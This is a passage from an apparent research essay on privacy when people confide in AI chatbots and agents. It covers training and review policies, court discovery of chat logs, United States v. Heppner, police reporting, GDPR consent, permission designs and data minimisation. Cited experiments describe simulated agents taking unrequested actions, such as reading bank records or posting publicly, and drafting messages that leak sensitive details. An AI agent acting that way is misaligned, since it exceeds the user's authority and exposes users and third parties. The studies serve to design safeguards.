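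| Assistant | Opting out of training, February 2026 | Human review, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A setting that leaves the chat history intact | Staff and contractors may read chats for safety, support and improvement. OpenAI gives no separate retention period |
| Gemini | Turning off "Keep Activity", which also turns off the chat history | Google disconnects chats from the account before review and keeps them for up to three years |
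| Claude | A setting that also cuts back-end storage from up to five years to 30 days | Staff may read chats for safety, investigations and, depending on settings, improvement. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven |
| Grok | A privacy setting on X | "Authorized personnel" may read chats to improve the model or investigate misuse. xAI gives no separate retention period |
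| DeepSeek | A right to opt out, with no clear description of the setting | Authorised staff may read chats for security and operations. DeepSeek gives no separate retention period |

Opting out did not always keep conversations out of training. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT or Grok could make the whole conversation available for training again. Anthropic could still use flagged chats to train its safety systems. X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 gave the company a licence to use prompts and outputs "for any purpose", which is hard to reconcile with Grok's opt-out.

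A company can also change its policies after someone has confided in its AI. Before September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only when users sent feedback. It then made training the default, but showed existing users the new setting when they had to accept the revised terms.

Only Google warned users in the product not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Disconnecting a chat from an account can still leave the user identifiable, because a request for sick leave, for example, can name the user's manager and employer.

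Training could in principle lead a model to repeat a private remark to a stranger, but the risk to any one person is probably small. Christakis cites an experiment in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. They could prompt it with the book's own words, but a stranger would not normally know how the employee's conversation began. A famous novel also tends to appear in training data many times, which makes memorising more likely.

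Advertising is a newer use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with US adults on its Free and Go plans. The advertisements were personalised by default, using past chats and stored memories if the user had memory turned on. The other four companies presented their chatbots as free of advertising at the time.

All five also promised not to sell users' data. They share it with contractors, though, and users typically can't find out which contractors see their conversations. Best AI Tools reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested 20 popular chatbots and found that 17 shared user information with third parties during ordinary sessions. Three sent the text of conversations to Microsoft's tracking tools, which is much more serious for someone discussing an illness.

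In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate the acceptability of 30 short scenarios in which their conversations went to a particular recipient for a particular purpose. People found the sharing more acceptable if someone had asked for their consent, made the chats anonymous or removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

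This result is surprising for contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as essential. One explanation Tran and colleagues offer is that people objected to the sharing no matter who received the data. Every scenario involved chats that had already been shared outside the setting where people typed them, so the survey doesn't show that people would be equally willing to confide in a hospital and an advertiser.

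### How conversations reach a court

A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, the transcripts in many of the cases came from the user's own device. Deleting a company's copy would not help someone whose phone still shows the chat.

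Police often don't need a warrant because people agree to a search. A student in Missouri let officers look through his phone after someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park. They found that he had asked ChatGPT that night, "Is there any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

In civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other. A teenager sued several social media companies, claiming that their apps had harmed his mental health. The defence obtained his intimate conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about money. The employee would face the same risk in a lawsuit about sick leave, since their health would be part of the dispute.

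### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can also reach the conversations of people who are not involved in a lawsuit. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so.

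On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, until further order, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order did not give the logs to anyone else, but it overrode a decision about deletion that users had reason to think was theirs.

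The two sides later agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations but disagreed about how much of it the news organisations should see. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected in its December brief that removing a name does not make an account of someone's finances or immigration status any less private. The users were not parties to the case and had no opportunity to object.

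OpenAI also argued that most of the sample was unnecessary. The news organisations estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed searching for those and using statistics about the rest. Wang concluded that the other conversations mattered too, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. That defence presumably depends in part on what people use ChatGPT for.

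District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang had relied on three safeguards: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties use the material. Stein did not accept that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method.

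Stein found the magistrate judge's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That is the standard for reviewing orders of this kind, so he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance.

OpenAI had relied on a precedent about wiretapped telephone calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded, because users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Voluntary disclosure does distinguish a chat from a wiretap, but patients also speak to doctors voluntarily, so it cannot alone explain why a confidence deserves less protection.

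In August 2026, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a user's privacy claims because she had accepted terms that allow it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A user can accept some disclosures and still object to others. Whether accepting such terms amounts to valid consent is a separate question.

### United States v. Heppner

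Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

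Attorney-client privilege protects communications that pass between a client and a lawyer, stay confidential, and serve to obtain or give legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of these features:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including in connection with litigation.
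- Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this perhaps a closer question, because Heppner wanted the reports for talks with his lawyers.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation so that lawyers can develop a case in private. Rakoff held that the doctrine did not apply, because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

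Rakoff's point about training is weaker than it appears, because he cited Anthropic's policy of February 2025, when, by Christakis's account, the company trained on consumer chats only if users sent feedback. The point about disclosure and the fact that Claude is not a lawyer do not depend on training.

Rakoff suggested that the result might have differed if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other questions the ruling left open, such as a lawyer's own use of AI, tools that are not open to the public, and companies with different privacy policies. Other district judges do not have to follow the decision, and Rakoff declined to follow an earlier ruling on work product from his own district.

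Rakoff held that if Heppner typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he gave up the privilege over it. This could matter a great deal for agents, because an agent with access to a mailbox can read a lawyer's letters without the user typing anything. The ruling doesn't settle whether connecting the mailbox also gives up the privilege. Courts have not treated ordinary use of online legal databases as giving up privilege, as Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) points out, although a lawyer's searches can reveal strategy.

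### Rulings that went the other way

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI materials of someone who had no lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* reasoned that using an AI platform does not disclose anything to an adversary, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons".

*AI Discovery After Heppner* (Gregg and Clinton, 2026) describes two later rulings with the same result. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado extended work product protection to a person who was "simultaneously the party and the advocate". In June, a New York state court blocked a subpoena that would have made OpenAI hand over a self-represented defendant's prompts.

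These results conflict less than they seem to. People generally give up attorney-client privilege by telling any outsider, but lose work product protection only if they tell an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will find out. Someone without a lawyer does the work a lawyer would do, so protecting their preparation fits Rakoff's view of what work product doctrine is for. The courts do disagree about whether an AI system is more like an outsider or a notebook. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's approach, and AI systems do reply to their users, unlike notebooks.

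A Texas court seems to have gone further and found a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute to be privileged, according to גיל (2026), *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Courts may also require a party to disclose prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge held that the prompts an expert witness's team used to select documents were part of the basis for her opinions. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

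None of the work product rulings would help the employee much, because the doctrine covers preparation for litigation and the employee mentioned the depression to get a few days off.

### When a company tells the police

Companies sometimes pass on what users say even when no court has ordered them to. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and refer some to human reviewers. Waldvogel and De Vynck quote its rule from April 2026, under which reviewers tell the police about "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

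In May 2026 the FBI passed such a report to police in Florida. A user had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police identified her and learned that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Another report led to the arrest of a man in Brazil who had said he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son.

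OpenAI has also faced criticism for not telling the police when it banned the account of the alleged attacker in a February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

The argument for reporting is that it could protect people like the woman in Florida, who could not protect herself from a plan she didn't know about. Apart from the person who made the plan, the company may have been the only one that knew of it. Many American states require or allow even therapists to break confidentiality to warn a potential victim. Waiting for a court order would be useless if nobody outside the company knows there is anything to ask for.

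There is also a safety argument for confidentiality. As with agents that report their users, people who expect a report will say less, and if someone hides violent thoughts, nobody can persuade them to get help. A reviewer also has less to go on than a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask questions. The reviewer may see only text that could be fiction, a joke or a passing rage. The company also has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous ones.

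A narrow rule for reporting imminent danger to other people seems defensible, because the possible harm is grave and the potential victim has not consented to the risk. The rule should not extend to drug use or depression merely because software can detect them. OpenAI would not tell the Post how many users it had reported, so outsiders cannot judge how often its reports are mistaken. Publishing the number of reports and their outcomes would help without identifying anyone.

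Alerts to families need a separate justification. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the suicide of a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. Parents can often act faster than the police, and a child in danger may need them to know. But the child may be confiding about a parent, as in the case of the teenager who asked about money, or the parent may be the source of the danger. Letting adults name a trusted contact in advance, and letting children choose from several responsible adults, could reduce this problem.

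### Should there be an AI privilege?

Altman has proposed giving conversations with AI the kind of legal protection that covers patients' conversations with doctors and clients' conversations with lawyers. He reasons that society protects those conversations because people need to speak openly to get help, and that people increasingly bring the same questions to AI. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) links this argument to an OpenAI post on teen safety, freedom and privacy.

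The argument is strongest for people who cannot afford a professional. A poor defendant who asks a chatbot about a weak point in their case may create evidence for the other side, whereas a rich one can discuss it with a lawyer in private. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, consider Rakoff's ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide.

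Rakoff, quoting the legal scholar Ira Robbins, gives the main objection in principle to a privilege for conversations with AI. Recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. An AI company has no comparable duty to put the user first. Lawmakers could create such a duty, but the company would then have to accept the obligations as well as the protection of privilege.

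Privilege also keeps relevant evidence from courts, which is why judges interpret it narrowly. In a Michigan lawsuit, a salesman asked ChatGPT whether his email provider could recover a message he had deleted. The judge later found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information. A broad privilege could have hidden that exchange. However, existing privileges have exceptions for people who seek help with a crime or fraud, and a new one could too.

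OpenAI has an interest in the proposal, because a privilege could make it harder for opponents in lawsuits to obtain its logs. That is a reason to give the privilege to users, who could then decide whether to waive it, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal also fits poorly with companies reserving the right to use conversations for other purposes. It would be odd for a company to tell a court that a conversation is too private to read if it had trained on that conversation and used it to choose advertisements.

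A limited privilege for people seeking medical or legal help would meet some of these objections if the company kept those conversations out of training and advertising. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" that would do this for sensitive conversations and strictly limit storage and human access. Even then, privilege would apply only in legal proceedings. It could stop the employer's lawyers from using the remark about depression, but not an agent from including it in an email to the manager.

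## Consent: what a person agrees to when confiding in an agent

When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a user's privacy claims, it relied on terms she had accepted. The employee has probably accepted similar terms, and chose to tell the agent about the depression. Neither act settles whether the agent may keep the remark, repeat it or act on it.

### What makes consent valid

Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 adds that people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. It also requires the company to be able to prove that it has consent, and to clearly distinguish the request for consent from other matters in the same document.

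The employee's consent would be informed if they knew which company receives the remark and what it will do with it, and specific if they agreed to a stated purpose, such as drafting this email. Consent is not freely given if refusing means losing something that doesn't depend on the data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) gives the example of a photo-editing app that requires users' location for advertising. Many of the companion-app users Chiu and Foote interviewed felt powerless over what the company did with their data. They could have refused to use the app, but agreement from people who feel this way is weak evidence of what they want.

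Withdrawing consent stops future use of the information but does not make earlier use unlawful, and it can't retrieve an email that a manager has already read.

Consent to the use of health data must meet a stricter standard. Under Article 9(2)(a), it must be explicit, meaning that the person expressly states their agreement, and it must cover one or more specified purposes. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that a company can sometimes rely on another ground instead. The employee was explicit about the depression but did not say what the company could do with that information.

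IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, explains that silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance should not count as consent. A user who never opened the settings has therefore not consented to having an illness remembered. Memory features that are on by default may still be legal, because companies can process ordinary personal data on other grounds, such as carrying out a contract. Claude's memory leaves out health unless the user chooses otherwise, which is closer to the consent the law describes. But the same choice also covers religion and politics, so a user who wants Claude to remember an allergy must agree to have those remembered too.

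### Telling, storing, sharing and acting

By typing the remark, the employee agrees to let the agent read it. Storing it requires a separate agreement, which should cover how long the agent keeps the remark and which later tasks it may use it for. Consent to sharing must specify the recipient, since someone may be happy for a doctor to know but not a manager. To act for the employee, the agent also needs authority. Data protection law governs how an agent uses information about the employee, but whether it may cancel a meeting or accept an offer in the employee's name is a different legal question.

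A user can make one of these agreements without making the others. One user may want the agent to remember a depressive episode, so that they don't have to explain it again, but never to mention it to anyone. Another may want the agent to email their manager about the episode and then forget it.

Ordinary language makes it hard to tell what a person has agreed to share. "Tell my manager I can't come in, I've been really depressed" contains an instruction and a reason, and the reason could be meant for the manager or only for the agent. A new human assistant would probably ask. An agent that includes the reason in its email to the manager without asking is assuming permission to share something that may have been said in confidence.

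### Would people say less if they knew?

The argument about agents ended with the claim that people would have withheld some of what they disclose, or set conditions, if they had known what agents can do. A direct test would vary what people know about an agent's connectors or its permission to act, then measure what they tell it. No such experiment has been found, nor has one that varies whether people know that a company's staff may later read the chat.

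*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* provides the closest evidence, which concerns memory. It presented a chatbot to 127 participants as either a forgetful stranger or a familiar companion. They talked to it twice, a day apart, once about loneliness and lost relationships and once about hobbies. When discussing loneliness, people felt somewhat more comfortable with the stranger (5.98 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.54 with the companion). The difference came mainly from people who discussed loneliness in their first session.

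People wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion. If that gap is real, a random person in the stranger group would write more than a random person in the companion group about 58% of the time. But the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 30 fewer words for the companion to three more. The two groups reported being equally honest.

The researchers logged everyone's messages to count the words, but did not read them. Participants who had heard that the chatbot would not remember their messages were correct, but they did not realize that the researchers would still keep a record.

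Survey researchers have studied warnings for much longer. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (2010), Couper, Singer and colleagues mailed real questionnaires to 8,000 American households on one of four subjects: sex, money, work or leisure. Some cover letters gave a one-in-ten chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers, some gave a one-in-a-million chance, and some did not mention the risk. Some of the letters that gave the odds also listed possible harms, such as a partner discovering an affair or an insurer raising its prices.

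For the questionnaire about sex, 22.3% of people replied when the letter did not mention risk, 25.8% when it gave odds of one in ten, and 16.4% when it gave the same odds and listed the consequences. Across all four subjects, giving the odds made no reliable difference to the reply rate, but listing the consequences lowered it. People who replied to a frightening letter left no more questions blank than people who replied to a plain one.

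If users of agents react similarly, a notice that "this agent can send email" would change little, but a warning that the agent could tell their manager about an illness might make some of them hold back. The comparison is loose. Each questionnaire offered little beyond the two dollars that came with it, whereas an employee who needs help with an email has a reason to keep typing. Also, fewer than three in ten people replied, and those who did may be unusually indifferent to risk.

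Reassurance has equally modest effects. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 meta-analysis by Singer and colleagues, found that stronger promises of confidentiality had no general benefit but helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. A promise can also backfire. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, by Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, describes three German experiments in which people took the mention of confidentiality as a sign that the questions would be delicate. An agent that explains at length how safe a secret is could have the same effect.

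People also respond to cues that have little to do with their risk. In four online experiments reported in *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) found that people revealed more private information to a frivolous, unprofessional-looking website than to an official-looking one, although the frivolous site gave them less reason for trust. The effect weakened when people had been led to think about privacy first.

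Giving people control over their information can lead them to reveal more. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students to fill in profiles for a university website. Students disclosed less when told that a random half of the profiles would be published than when told that all of them would be. Random selection made publication less likely but gave students less control over it. Permission settings could therefore encourage people to confide more in an agent, and leave them more exposed if the settings control less than they seem to.

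The timing of a notice also affects what people disclose. In *Sleights of Privacy* (2013), Adjerid and colleagues found that students disclosed less after reading notices that described a riskier use of their answers, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions weakened this effect. Someone who reads about an agent's memory when installing it may confide in it weeks later.

Notices can still work when they contain something people did not know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Labelling it as AI added little, since 98% of people without the label also recognised that they had talked to a chatbot. About a fifth of those who saw the notice about persuasion could not correctly recall it at the end. The experiment measured persuasion, not disclosure, but people who write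 notices for agents face a similar choice between stating the obvious fact that the agent is a machine and the less obvious fact that it can write to the user's manager.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Some people would probably say less if they had a specific consequence in mind as they typed. There is little reason to expect a general warning to have the same effect, and ignoring one does not necessarily mean accepting the risk.

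### One permission at setup

The simplest way to obtain consent is to ask once, when the user connects an account. This avoids later interruptions and may be enough for an agent with one narrow job, because the user can foresee everything it is likely to do.

Consent given at the start works badly for confidences, because people don't yet know what they will say. *Chatbot Confessions* found that 60% of the private details in longer conversations came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. A permission given on the first day also has to cover tasks that nobody had thought of then, as Robb found with "always allow".

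A single answer about data sharing also fits people's preferences poorly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu and colleagues had 203 Americans imagine training a personal assistant in 2049. For requests such as planning a trip or getting support during pregnancy, participants decided which data each app could have, choosing from four answers that ranged from "always share" to "never share". *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the same person might share their location for one purpose and refuse it for another, and that people seldom agreed with one another. The assistant was imaginary, so the answers show what people think they would want.

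### Separate permissions to remember, connect and act

Consent involves distinct agreements, and separate permissions would let the employee make them one at a time. The employee could allow the agent to read the calendar but not change it, or to use the remark today without remembering it. It is less certain whether people use such permissions well.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or posting publicly that the user was away.

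One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Approve flagged actions | Own rules |
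|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Let the assistant read private messages when asked | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. Brandimarte and colleagues' result suggests another possibility, that writing the rules made people feel protected and therefore less careful, but Yan did not test this.

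The last row of the table exaggerates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for private information did not get the question. The first row counts everyone and still shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Only the difference from the group that approved every action held up after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the group with its own rules, so assignment was not fully random.

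People sometimes welcome actions they did not request. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Excluding that call, the group that saw every action approved 32% of the unrequested ones, and the group with its own rules approved 61% of those it saw. The simulated day used invented data, and people may guard their own messages more closely.

"Never" was the firmest rule, and stopped 31 unrequested actions without the user having to decide again. But the rule only works if software recognises which tools it covers. Yan tested a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions, and a "never" rule relying on it would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The categories were also so broad that a rule against sending information would stop the agent from sending the sick-leave email as well as from revealing the depression.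 Separate permissions seem most useful for the few things a user is sure about, and they would need to cover kinds of information as well as kinds of action.

### A question at the moment of use

If an agent asks for approval just before acting, the user can consider details that a rule written in advance lacks. This worked best in Yan's experiment, although people still approved about four in ten of the unrequested actions.

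Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. That is tolerable for 18 actions in a short experiment, but a personal agent may take hundreds of steps a week. Asking only about flagged actions cut the questions from 18 to 10 and blocked nearly as many unrequested actions. The six-point difference could be due to chance. However, the model in that experiment had flagged all seven unrequested actions. If a model fails to flag one, the user isn't asked about it and can't refuse it.

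Another way to reduce the number of questions is to remember an approval but limit its reach. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that reuses an approval only for the same tool and within set bounds. Permission to send one address to one buyer would not extend to the next buyer. The system is meant to make it less dangerous to choose "Always Allow" simply to stop the prompts, and the researchers asked their volunteers how often they did this. They tested the system on only 16 people.

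The question can also come earlier, when the user confides something. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel that appears when someone sends a chatbot a message containing sensitive information. An agent could use a similar panel to ask the employee whether to use the remark only for this email or keep it for later. This would avoid a delay between the disclosure and the notice, but an employee in distress may not welcome a form in reply.

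The wording of a consent request probably matters as much as its timing. An employee who has already asked an agent to email their manager will naturally say yes to "Send email to manager?", whereas "Tell your manager that you have depression?" makes the consequence explicit. Couper and colleagues' letters suggest that people respond more to consequences than to abstract risks, but nobody has compared these two kinds of question for an agent.

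### A preview of the outgoing message

In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 63.7% of the 300 American participants said they would rather review the agent's reply before it was sent than let it go automatically. The experiment also tested whether reviewing the reply protected them.

Each person wrote a message for one of six invented situations, such as updating colleagues on Slack or answering a mother's question about work. They then read an agent's version and chose the message they preferred or said both were good. The researchers did not mention privacy until afterwards, when they pointed out what the agent had revealed and asked how harmful each disclosure was.

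On average, people's own drafts contained 15.7% of the information that they later rated as harmful to reveal. The versions they chose contained 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's version. The 55.0% figure is reasonable for an agent that sends its draft unless someone objects. But people were choosing the better message, and might have noticed more of the harmful information if asked whether to remove anything.

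The experiment does not show how often today's agents overshare, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose replies that contained every sensitive item, and the models that wrote them, such as GPT-3.5, are long out of date. The finding about the reviewers may hold up better. Only 28.3% of participants were in the group that rejected the agent's version and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the messages mainly on qualities such as tone and wording, so a newer model that writes better could make an unwanted detail easier to overlook.

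Highlighting identifying details may help people decide what to share. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterward, one group could edit the transcript freely, another saw the identifying details marked, each with a suggested replacement such as "local school district" for the district's name, and a third could not edit.

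People who saw the marks removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more than before, partly because they added to their answers. Both groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor test of whether a preview works. The edited answers were as relevant, clear and specific as those of people who could not edit. The marks helped least when people had the most identifying details to remove. Those people cut only 36% of them, compared with 62% among people with the fewest.

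An agent could similarly underline "depressive episode" in the draft to the manager and suggest "a health reason" instead. This seems the most promising of these designs for outgoing messages, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues' participants reviewed their own words rather than an agent's, and the software looked for names, dates and places, which are easier to detect than a fact that is appropriate to share with a doctor but not with a manager. A preview also doesn't cover the pages an agent visits or changes it makes to its advice without telling the user.

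### People who never consented

In all four designs, only the user is asked for consent, not the other people whose messages are in the mailbox. Suppose a friend once wrote to the employee about being treated for depression. The friend agreed to tell the employee, but did not agree to share this with an agent or the company that runs it.

The employee cannot consent on her friend's behalf, because under the GDPR consent must come from the person the data are about. The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the employee is probably free to search old emails with an agent, but this exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent. To handle the friend's health data, the company therefore needs a legal ground other than the employee's permission, and it is not obvious which of the remaining exceptions in Article 9 would fit a private email.

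Users protect other people's secrets inconsistently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' situations, the agent's reply to a friend about a job revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. People almost never revealed it in their own drafts, and one participant who noticed it in the agent's version objected that it violated the man's trust. But participants who played a therapist posting on Facebook included 38.5% of the sensitive details about a patient's recovery in their own drafts. On average, people rated such disclosures as less harmful than ones about their own lives. The situations also differed in audience and subject, so this does not prove that people care less about others' privacy.

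Asking the user more often would not give the friend a say. In Yan's experiment, between a third and three quarters of the people who were asked let the assistant read private messages for a task that did not need them. The senders of those messages had no part in the decision. Asking every sender is hardly practical for a mailbox that goes back ten years.

The same problem arises when a human secretary opens the post, and people generally accept it because they expect the secretary to be discreet. An agent could follow a similar rule by reading the friend's email when the employee asks about it, but keeping her illness out of its memory and out of messages to anyone else. This duty would protect her without assuming that she had consented. She would still have no way to check that the agent followed the rule, and would usually not know that it had read her email.

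## Data minimisation: limiting what is collected, kept and passed on

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and passing on no more personal data than the purpose needs. It can protect people who never saw a permission prompt, or who approved one too quickly, because an agent can't reveal a fact it never received, except by guessing. The friend who once wrote to the employee about depression never had a chance to consent, but an agent that opened only what its task required would not open her email.

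### The legal principle

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. IDPC's *Data Protection Principles* also sets out Article 5(1)(b), which requires those purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate. The amount of data a company may hold therefore depends on what the data is for. Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that data minimisation sets no absolute upper limit. A hospital may need thousands of facts about a patient, while a newsletter needs an email address.

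The word "adequate" means that too little data can also be a fault. An agent that asked for sick leave without giving the dates would have passed on too little. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to identify the minimum data they need, hold that much and no more, and be able to show that they have processes for doing so. The company has this duty whether or not the user has read the settings.

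Minimisation differs from secrecy because it lets a fact go to whoever needs it. It also differs from anonymisation, which breaks the link between the data and the person and so wouldn't work for a sick-leave email, where the manager has to know who will be absent. Security keeps out people who have no right to the data, but it doesn't determine whether the company should have the data at all. A company that kept an encrypted record of the employee's depression for ten years might have excellent security and still break the minimisation principle.

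*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, distinguishes minimisation from access control, which determines who may see what. According to the survey, researchers developed these ideas for stored data and single releases, whereas an agent can disclose information over many steps.

### What an open-ended assistant needs

A payroll system's purpose is easy to state. If an assistant's purpose is to help with whatever comes up, almost any remark might be useful one day, so limiting data to what is "necessary" excludes almost nothing. Such a broad purpose is also hard to reconcile with a rule that purposes must be specified. A more workable reading treats each task as a separate purpose. Writing a sick-leave email requires the manager's address and the dates, while answering a question about side effects the next day requires the illness and the medication.

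Even for a single task, people can disagree about what is necessary. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) made this measurable by looking for the most private version of a message that still gets a good enough answer, meaning one whose usefulness is at least a chosen minimum, γ.

The software finds the personal details in a message and can keep each one, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York"), or replace it with a placeholder. It starts with the most heavily redacted version and restores details until the answer passes a test. For this test, the software puts the real details back into the answer, and a judge model compares the result with the answer to the original message.

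The researchers tried this on 315 real chatbot messages, each with at least three kinds of personal detail. With GPT-5 writing the answers, the search removed 85.7% of the details and made another 8.6% vaguer. With the smallest model they tested, it had to keep 69.7% of the details. The amount of personal detail needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

This doesn't mean that users could leave out 86% of what they say, because many of the details were names, places and employers, which software can easily put back afterwards. The search can measure how much of a message was necessary, but it can't protect that message because it needs the answer to the full version for comparison. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose the necessary details directly, the models mostly kept too much, often making a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. An agent that decides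 for itself will therefore probably overestimate what it needs.

### Before a message leaves the device

How removing a detail affects the answer depends on what the user wants from the conversation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had a scoring model compare the answers. When users wanted a task carried out, removing health information raised the score slightly, by 0.19 points. When they wanted a personal conversation, it lowered the score by 5.78 points. Removing social information during a task lowered the score by 14.25 points, perhaps because an assistant can't write to a manager without knowing who the manager is.

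The points have no natural unit, and some averages probably rest on few cases because the prompts were spread over 42 combinations of purpose and information. Still, the pattern fits the sick-leave example. The email works just as well without the diagnosis, but a conversation about how the employee is coping has to include it.

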